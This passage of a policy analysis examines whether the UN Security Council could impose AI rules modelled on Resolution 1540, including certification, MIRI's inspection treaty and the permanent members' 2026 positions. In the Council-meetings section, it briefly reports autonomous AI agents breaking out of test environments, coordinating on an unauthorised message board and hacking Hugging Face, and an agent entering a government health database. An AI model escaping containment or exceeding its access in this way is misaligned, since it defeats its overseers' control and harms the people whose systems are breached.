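A Council resolution could make the evaluations compulsory. In Resolution 1617 (2005) the Council "strongly urged" states to follow the FATF's recommendations but did not order them to. An AI resolution could "decide" that every state with a large data centre must admit evaluators and let them publish their findings. The evaluators would also need a written standard to grade against, and the 1540 Committee's experience suggests that a committee of diplomats should not write it. In 2011 the Council asked the 1540 Committee to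 consider preparing a technical guide for states. The 1540 Committee (2025) reports that by October 2025 it had approved a voluntary guide on export controls.

### Market access for certified countries

Trager and colleagues propose making trade conditional on certification. States would set up an International AI Organization to certify countries whose regulation of civilian AI met international minimum standards. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would not certify companies or models.

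This division of labour would keep trade secrets away from international officials, which matters to countries with frontier developers. Small countries that could not afford testers, such as one with a rented data centre and no staff able to test a model, could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with uncertified AI anywhere in their supply chain, and could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to countries without a certificate. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a requirement for certification. Sanctions usually fail because each government hopes that others will bear the cost. Under this plan, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate, so governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

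Aviation, one of the plan's models, offers some evidence that penalties can work. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and audits how governments supervise their airlines. The United States similarly assesses countries whose airlines fly there, and if a country fails, its airlines cannot add routes to the United States. American regulators downgraded Mexico in May 2021. Mexico changed its aviation law, hired and trained more inspectors, and regained its rating in September 2023. Its airlines were losing business to American competitors throughout, so they had reason to want their government to improve. But the United States could impose this penalty because it controlled the routes, and Mexico could not realistically have done the same to the United States.

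The import ban would be much harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. Customs officers can see which airline a plane belongs to, but they cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump. Programmers now use AI for so much of their work that a strict ban could cover almost anything containing software. With open-weight models, even the manufacturer might not know where a supplier's tools came from. Restrictions on chips and cloud services would be more practical because there are fewer sellers and they know their customers. But chips already delivered would keep working, so the restrictions would take a few years to have much effect.

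Certification also demands less of powerful states than it appears to. The plan leaves out AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services, so a government could avoid the standards by taking over a developer's work, as it could under a resolution modelled on Resolution 1540. Trager and colleagues accept this because they expect serious risks to appear first in private development and think military agreements will take longer. If the organisation refused to certify the United States or China, its other members would have to give up many of the world's best models, so they would be more likely to lower the standard than to refuse. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could begin and admit others later, but such a group would have little to withhold unless it included the main chipmakers or a very large market.

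The Council could help most with trade law. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade normally bars members of the World Trade Organization from treating one member's goods worse than another's, but Article XXI(c) allows exceptions for action a country takes under its UN Charter obligations to maintain peace and security. If the Council "decided" that states must restrict chip exports to countries without adequate controls, exporters could rely on this exception. If it only "called upon" states to restrict them, states would have no such obligation, and a challenger would have a stronger case.

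The Council could also tell every state to apply for certification, though this would revive the 2004 complaint that a few governments were writing rules for everyone else. Developing countries already see chip restrictions as a way to hold them back. The complaint would be easier to answer if the same resolution guaranteed certified countries access to chips. Resolution 1540 offers no such guarantee to states that comply.

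### A treaty with inspectors

MIRI's draft treaty against superintelligence, in the version published with If Anyone Builds It, would give an international agency direct access to data centres to continuously monitor all declared clusters of AI chips. The agency could station inspectors there, install tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity and heat, and rerun a sample of the work on its own machines to check whether the operator had described it honestly. If the agency could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

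For suspected secret sites, the draft borrows the "challenge inspection" from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A member presents its evidence to the agency's fifteen-member council, which can order an inspection by majority vote. The country concerned must admit the inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. The agency can order up to twenty such inspections a year in one country. The inspected country has a say in who the inspectors are and could use this to cause delay, so the agency would have to agree on lists of names beforehand.

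Employees would be another source of information. Governments would have to protect people who report violations, cancel any secrecy agreements that would silence them, and offer them and their families asylum. These rules could be as useful as the cameras, because an employee may know about a training run that the company has disguised. The Council could impose them by resolution, without a treaty.

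A member that breaks the rules could face extra monitoring or have to give up its chips. The agency's council could also call for sanctions. From the start, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines to make them, to countries outside the treaty. Even ordinary chips would need the agency's approval if they were made with a 28-nanometre process, which entered mass production around 2011, or a more advanced one. That would affect many phones, cars and household appliances. A country might well join to avoid such a penalty, but a government that wanted chips only for its hospitals would have reason to call it excessive.

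Members could leave with twelve months' notice, compared with three under the NPT. But a departing country would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making machines or disable them under supervision. This addresses a weakness of the NPT, which North Korea left after using its time as a member to acquire nuclear technology. However, a government determined to leave might refuse to do either.

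As a last resort, Article XII allows members to take "protective actions" against any country, inside or outside the treaty, if there is credible evidence that it is building superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, members would first have to try milder measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. They would have to state publicly what they were attacking and when they would stop, and the agency's council would review the action afterwards.

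The draft makes a weak argument that such a strike would be self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments and lawyers extend it to imminent attacks, but training a model is far from either. Members can promise each other not to treat a strike as aggression, but that promise would not bind a country that never joined. If that country had nuclear weapons, the strike could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. According to the UN Security Council's record, Pakistan declared when it voted for Resolution 1540 that it would accept no demand for access to its nuclear and strategic facilities, "much less inspections". It would presumably say the same about a military data centre.

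The treaty's demands on powerful states depend on the version. In the version open to all countries, the five permanent members of the Security Council have guaranteed seats on the agency's council, but each has one vote and no veto. Eight council members could therefore send inspectors to an American or Chinese data centre against that government's wishes. In the version that MIRI designed for the United States and China, the two countries decide by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. This version would rely more on each country's intelligence services to catch the other cheating, and on the fear that the agreement would collapse if they did. Both versions also limit what governments themselves may train, unlike the Resolution 1540 model or certification.

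A Council resolution could extend parts of such a treaty to countries outside it, as Resolution 2118 did with Syria. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, but its membership took effect only on 14 October. The resolution made the inspection plan of the convention's agency binding at once, and Al-Bab notes that inspections were to begin by 1 October. By the following summer, inspectors had overseen the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria had declared. But they had not found everything, and in April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. UN investigators held the Syrian government responsible. Inspectors would probably find undeclared AI chips more easily in a large data centre, which uses a great deal of power, than in a group of seventeen servers.

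For AI, the Council could require every state outside the treaty to declare its large chip clusters, admit the agency's inspectors and stop its companies from training models above the treaty's limits. The treaty's members would no longer need a doubtful claim of self-defence to demand access. The Council could leave any use of force to a separate decision, as Britain and Germany promised in 2004, and that restriction would make an AI resolution safer than Article XII would. But any permanent member could veto that separate decision to protect itself or an ally, and a permanent member outside the treaty could veto the resolution itself.

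## Whether the permanent members would agree to a resolution on AI

The permanent members might agree to a narrow resolution against terrorists who use AI to make weapons. But under its present policy, the United States would almost certainly veto a broad resolution requiring every state to license frontier developers. Resolution 1540 passed unanimously in 2004 because it targeted people none of the five members wanted to protect, whereas controls on frontier AI would mainly affect companies in two of the five.

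### How Resolution 1540 won a unanimous vote

In a speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2003, President Bush called for every state to make the spread of weapons of mass destruction a crime, adopt strict export controls and secure sensitive materials within its borders. These requests became the core of paragraphs 2 and 3 of Resolution 1540. Few governments were inclined to trust him on the subject. Six months earlier the United States and Britain had invaded Iraq over weapons that inspectors had not found, and France, Russia and China had opposed the war.

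The United States and Britain led the drafting and negotiated first with the other three permanent members. Khan confessed midway through these talks. On 11 February 2004 Bush described Khan's network in a speech and urged the Council to act quickly. The elected members received a draft on 24 March, five weeks before the vote.

China's main demand was that the sponsors remove the word "interdiction" from the resolution. The United States wanted the resolution to support interdiction because in May 2003 it had launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, a group of countries that cooperate to stop and search ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. The sponsors took the word out. Paragraph 10 only calls on states to take "cooperative action" against trafficking, consistent with international law, so it gives navies no new right to board ships.

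Other governments wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarmament. The sponsors added a passage to the preamble recalling that all states must fulfil their arms control and disarmament obligations. Iran called the passage cosmetic because it created no new duty. The sponsors also extended the 1540 Committee's term from six months in the March draft to up to two years. This gave the Council time to review what states did, but kept an end date for governments that disliked being supervised.

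France, Russia and the Philippines had become sponsors of Resolution 1540 by the time of the vote, although the Philippine delegate had complained about its equal obligations six days earlier. China voted for the resolution but did not sponsor it.

### Why the vote cost the permanent members little

None of the five permanent members stood to gain from terrorists acquiring nerve gas. The United States had suffered the attacks of 2001, Russia was fighting militants from Chechnya, and all five feared that weapons material could be stolen. They also already had most of the required laws. China, for example, had issued export control regulations for missile, chemical and biological items in 2002. Most of the new work therefore fell on other countries.

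The resolution also did not restrict the permanent members' arsenals, because it covers only actors without the lawful authority of a state, and a government's own weapons programme has that authority. Dropping interdiction from the draft removed the only measure that might have affected Chinese shipping.

The United States and China would have to do most of the policing under a resolution on AI, and both can veto it. Their laboratories develop the vast majority of the leading models, according to Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors*, and both governments treat these companies as national assets. After President Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping in November 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed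 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that believes this will be reluctant to let a Council resolution slow its companies down, even if the same rule binds its rival. It would also suspect the rival of enforcing the rule less strictly.

The other three permanent members have less at stake. France has Mistral, which publishes open-weight models, and Britain has the headquarters of Google DeepMind, but neither country has an AI industry on the American or Chinese scale.

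Agreement is favoured by one difference from 2004, which is that some of the companies an AI resolution would control are asking for international standards, while nobody in the weapons trade did. When their chief executives addressed the Council in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common ways to measure capabilities and assess risks, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for global standards for testing models (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Neither asked for a licence requirement under Chapter VII, and companies sometimes favour general principles and then oppose the detailed law. Still, their support would make it harder for a government to claim that it was blocking a resolution to protect them.

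### The Council's meetings on AI

Britain chaired the Council's first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told members that they could not leave the development of AI to private companies alone. China supported a central role for the UN in setting principles. Russia's delegate, Dmitry Polyanskiy, questioned whether the subject belonged in the Council. He said it needed a scientific discussion, possibly lasting years, in specialised bodies that had already begun one.

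The American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired the second meeting, on 19 December 2024. It had nineteen speakers and lasted a little over two hours, according to Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said AI was not "a cake for a small group of people" and opposed discriminatory barriers (Zhang, *AI is not a cake for a small group of people*, 2024). By then, the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China for two years.

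President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea chaired an open debate on 24 September 2025. Many speakers, including Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, wanted formal measures to control military uses of AI. But Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the United States would "totally reject" any attempt by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

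The joint statement of 31 December 2025 shows how little the Security Council's members could agree on AI. Slovenia initiated it on the last day of its Council term, and Denmark, Greece and France supported it, so France was the only permanent member to take part. The four states promised to "remain seized" of what AI means for the Council's work, the usual phrase for keeping a subject open. The Stimson Center attributes the careful wording to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

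The tense talks in September 2026 over a presidential statement on terrorism, planned as the Council's first in five years, are only partial evidence of how members would vote on an AI resolution. A presidential statement creates no legal duties but needs all fifteen members to agree, while a binding resolution can pass with six abstentions.

France then held a ministerial meeting on 23 September, during its month as Council president. It was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The UN's scientific panel on AI had just described how a swarm of autonomous OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments in July, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face. On the day of the meeting, Australia's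 prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibilities because it makes dangerous expertise in biology, chemistry and hacking easier to obtain. That argument is close to the finding an AI resolution would need under Article 39. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, answered that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China called for shared governance.

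The Council returned to the subject on 24 November, in an open debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Secretary-General António Guterres called for common baselines for frontier AI and a multilateral framework with independent oversight, and said accountability must extend to the companies that build the systems (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He has no vote in the Council, and his term ends on 31 December 2026.

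### American, Chinese and Russian positions

The American position hardened during 2026. In June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told governments to see AI chiefly as an opportunity rather than something to restrict, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). On 22 September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and mocked people who said AI would kill everyone (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). He repeated his opposition to global rules in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

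A resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 would answer part of the American objection, and might have been enough to meet Kratsios's 2025 complaint about centralised control, because each government would regulate its own companies and no central agency would control AI. It would not meet Trump's objection to rules that hold AI back, whoever enforces them. His administration is also challenging AI laws passed by American states, so it is unlikely to accept stronger ones from the Council.

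Yet the United States has been willing to make bilateral agreements with China. On 21 September 2026, ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported an American proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. By the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, they had agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The Council meeting at which Kratsios rejected global governance took place during the same visit.

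According to Bessent, the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that a human must be involved in any major military action that uses AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. These agreements concern emergencies and the two governments' own armed forces. Neither government has promised to license or inspect private developers.

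The two governments use different names for the subject. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has replaced it with "super intelligence", and that the White House said Xi had agreed to the change. But the Chinese text of the September agreement, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, refers throughout to AI. American statements about "superintelligence" therefore usually mean AI in general, not the systems far beyond human ability that MIRI wants to ban. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen but had not gone into a definition.

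China is more open to international rules. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes it as not opposed to oversight within a UN framework. But China usually means bodies in which all countries take part, and it could support those and still oppose a Chapter VII decision that binds its own companies. It would probably also ask for something in return, and guaranteed access to chips is an obvious candidate. China has complained for years that export controls hold back peaceful technology, and at the March 2026 briefing on the 1540 Committee, Fu called for recognition of every country's legitimate security concerns (Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026)).

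The United States is moving in the opposite direction. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department again tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. With a licence, the best chip China may buy is NVIDIA's H200, which Bessent called second-tier.

Russia has no developer close to the frontier, so a resolution would have little effect on its industry, but it would still have reasons to object. Western countries have restricted chip sales to Russia since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and a Council duty to control chip exports would give those restrictions a UN justification. Russia has also opposed new topics in the 1540 Committee, consistent with its 2023 argument that AI belongs in other forums. But it sponsored Resolution 1540, and it has usually supported measures against terrorists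 that don't restrict governments.

Britain and France would probably vote for most versions. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted a single set of global principles and standards, and planned to make AI the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

### A narrow resolution on terrorist misuse

A narrow resolution would cover only non-state actors who use AI to seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Amodei similarly proposed to the Council in September 2026 that countries start with agreements they could all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

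A group of American and Chinese specialists has considered whether their governments could cooperate on such threats. They belong to an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Chan argues that both countries want to prevent AI-assisted attacks on their infrastructure and people. He proposes common safety guidelines for what models may output about hacking, chemistry and biology, so that a terrorist refused by an American model cannot turn to a laxer Chinese one, or the reverse. He also wants the two governments to set up an emergency channel, which they agreed to do in September 2026, and to share information about people who have tried to misuse models.

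Two Chinese replies to Chan help explain why a narrow text could succeed. Zheng Lefeng stresses that the aim would be to keep dangerous capabilities from third parties, without either country limiting the other's AI development. The same feature made Resolution 1540 acceptable in 2004. Qi Haotian argues that cooperation should deal with specific dangerous uses, advance in small steps and leave room for economic development. A ban on AI-assisted weapons would meet these conditions more easily than a licensing system.

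Zheng also wants the two countries to take the subject to the UN, clarify what states must do to prevent misuse, and connect AI with the UN's work on terrorism. He mentions the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance as places to start. Neither can impose binding duties, so a government that wanted them would eventually have to propose a treaty or go to the Council.

Michael O'Hanlon, an American member of the group, is less hopeful. Computers and biological laboratories have no large, distinctive buildings for inspectors to find, and states have never agreed on a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. He doubts that information-sharing and safety standards will be enough unless the major powers stop using new technology against one another. This argues more against relying on a narrow resolution than against adopting one. The Council passed Resolution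 1540 without a verification system, and several permanent members would probably find an AI resolution easier to accept without one.

The difficulty is that the parts most likely to pass would change the least:

| Duty on states | Who would bear the cost | Main obstacle among the permanent members |
|---|---|---|
| Make it a crime to use AI to seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Terrorists and criminals | Little opposition, but Resolution 1540 already requires most of this |
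| Share information about people who try | Police, intelligence services and AI companies | Distrust between the United States and China |
| Make developers test for dangerous help and block it | Frontier developers, including those that publish open-weight models | American opposition to global rules, and the importance of open release to Chinese companies |
| License frontier training and guard model weights | Frontier developers and large data centres | A probable American veto, and China's likely demand for chips |

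A resolution that contained only the first duty would add little to the law, and it would not stop a company from releasing a model that helped people make pathogens. But it would contain the Council's first finding that a use of AI threatens the peace, and later resolutions could build on that finding, as Resolution 1540 built on the 1992 statement. Some parliaments would also update their laws.

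The third duty is what would make a narrow resolution useful. The Council could first request it, using the phrase "calls upon", and make it binding later. In that form, the United States might accept it because its leading developers already test whether their models give dangerous help with biology, and China could present it as a safety standard for its exports.

Cyberattacks would be harder to include than biological weapons. The two governments accuse each other of hacking, and each suspects the other of tolerating criminals or using them as cover. A resolution that required states to stop AI-assisted hacking by private groups would raise the question of which groups were really private. A version limited to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would avoid most of this problem, and has a reasonable chance of passing if a permanent member is willing to work on it for some months,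 as the United States was in 2003.

### A broad resolution on frontier developers

A broad AI resolution would impose the licensing, testing and security duties in the illustrative clauses. These duties would bind the United States even if it abstained, so an administration that rejects global rules would veto the resolution.

American policy could change, however, after Trump's term ends in January 2029. The Biden administration was friendlier to the UN and led the negotiation of the General Assembly's non-binding resolution on AI in March 2024, which China also sponsored. But it did not ask the Security Council to control developers. Under a president with similar views, a US veto would no longer be certain, but a yes vote would still not be likely.

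China might also refuse. If the compute limit were low enough to cover its open-weight models, every new release would need official approval, while American companies that keep their weights private would have less to change. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned the Council about concentrating powerful AI in a few companies and countries, and called for more open-source tools. Chinese diplomats could make much the same argument. If the limit covered only the largest training runs, most of the burden would fall on American companies, and the United States would object instead.

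The United States and China would therefore have to settle the terms between themselves first. The Iran nuclear agreement is a precedent for doing this outside the Council. Iran, the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union concluded it on 14 July 2015, and the Council endorsed it unanimously six days later in Resolution 2231. By then, the governments that mattered most had already made their compromises. The United States and China could bring an agreement on AI developers to the Council in the same way, and the resolution would then extend it to all other states.

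The two countries could eventually hold such a negotiation through the dialogue they set up in September 2026. In 2024 they agreed that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and in 2026 they extended this to major military actions. But a duty to let officials examine a company's models would be far more intrusive than either promise, and each side would want proof that the other was complying. A broad resolution is therefore very unlikely before 2029, and after that it would depend more on a bilateral agreement than on events in the Council.

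### The Iran veto and the state of the Council

On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed the American draft to keep UN experts monitoring the sanctions on Iran for another year. Eleven members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, according to Euronews' *UN Security Council fails to adopt US-backed Iran sanctions resolution* (2026). The draft would have passed without the vetoes. It concerned the spread of nuclear weapons, an issue on which the permanent members used to cooperate fairly well.

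The veto is weaker evidence about AI than it looks. Russia and China say the sanctions no longer exist, so voting to monitor them would have meant giving up their legal position. No such dispute surrounds AI. The Council has also agreed on a related matter in worse conditions, when it unanimously renewed the 1540 Committee's mandate in November 2022, nine months after Russia invaded Ukraine.

The Iran veto does, though, resemble Russia's veto in March 2024 of the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The sanctions themselves stayed in force. In both cases the vetoes removed independent experts who reported on a country friendly with a permanent member. These vetoes and the deadlocks in the 1540 Committee suggest that a ban on terrorist misuse of AI could survive the rivalry in the Council, but that a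 technical staff with access to companies would be a likely target for a veto, either in the first vote or when its mandate came up for renewal.

### Whether a disaster would change positions

Governments can change their minds quickly after an attack. On 11 September 2001 only four states had ratified the treaty against financing terrorism, and seventeen days later the Council imposed many of the treaty's rules on every country. In July 2001 the Bush administration had rejected a protocol, negotiated for more than six years, that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. By late September it was asking the Council to make counter-terrorism rules binding on all states. An AI disaster might similarly lead a government that rejects global rules to become their main sponsor.

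But the attacks did not change the American view of the protocol. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States that autumn, and investigators later concluded that the spores had come from a US Army laboratory. In December 2001 the United States still proposed ending the negotiations on the protocol. It had rejected inspections partly to protect the secrets of American companies. It was willing to impose duties aimed at terrorists, but not to let outsiders into its own laboratories. This example suggests that a disaster would make a narrow resolution much easier to pass and a broad one only somewhat easier.

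Agreement would depend largely on who was to blame. If a terrorist group killed thousands of people with a pathogen it had designed with AI, all five permanent members could condemn it, as they did Al Qaeda. They might even agree on compulsory testing for biological risks. But if a company's model caused the deaths by accident, its government would have reason to dispute the facts and shield the company from foreign demands. Agreement would be harder still if nobody knew where an attack had come from. Chan gives the example of a group that makes its attack look like the work of another country.

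The COVID-19 pandemic suggests that the Council may be slow to act after a disaster if its members don't agree on who caused it. The Council did not adopt its first resolution on the pandemic until July 2020, after the United States and China had spent months arguing over whether to mention the World Health Organization. The resolution called for ceasefires so that aid could get through.

The incidents of 2026 have had a smaller effect. The attack on Hugging Face and the intrusions into government systems helped bring AI before the Council in September and may have encouraged the United States and China to set up their incident channel. But they did not move the United States closer to accepting binding rules.

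How quickly the Council can act after a disaster also depends on whether it has a text ready to adopt, as it did in 2001 with the treaty on terrorist financing. Governments that want a workable AI resolution then would have to negotiate its definitions beforehand, while the largest developers' home countries still see little need for a resolution.
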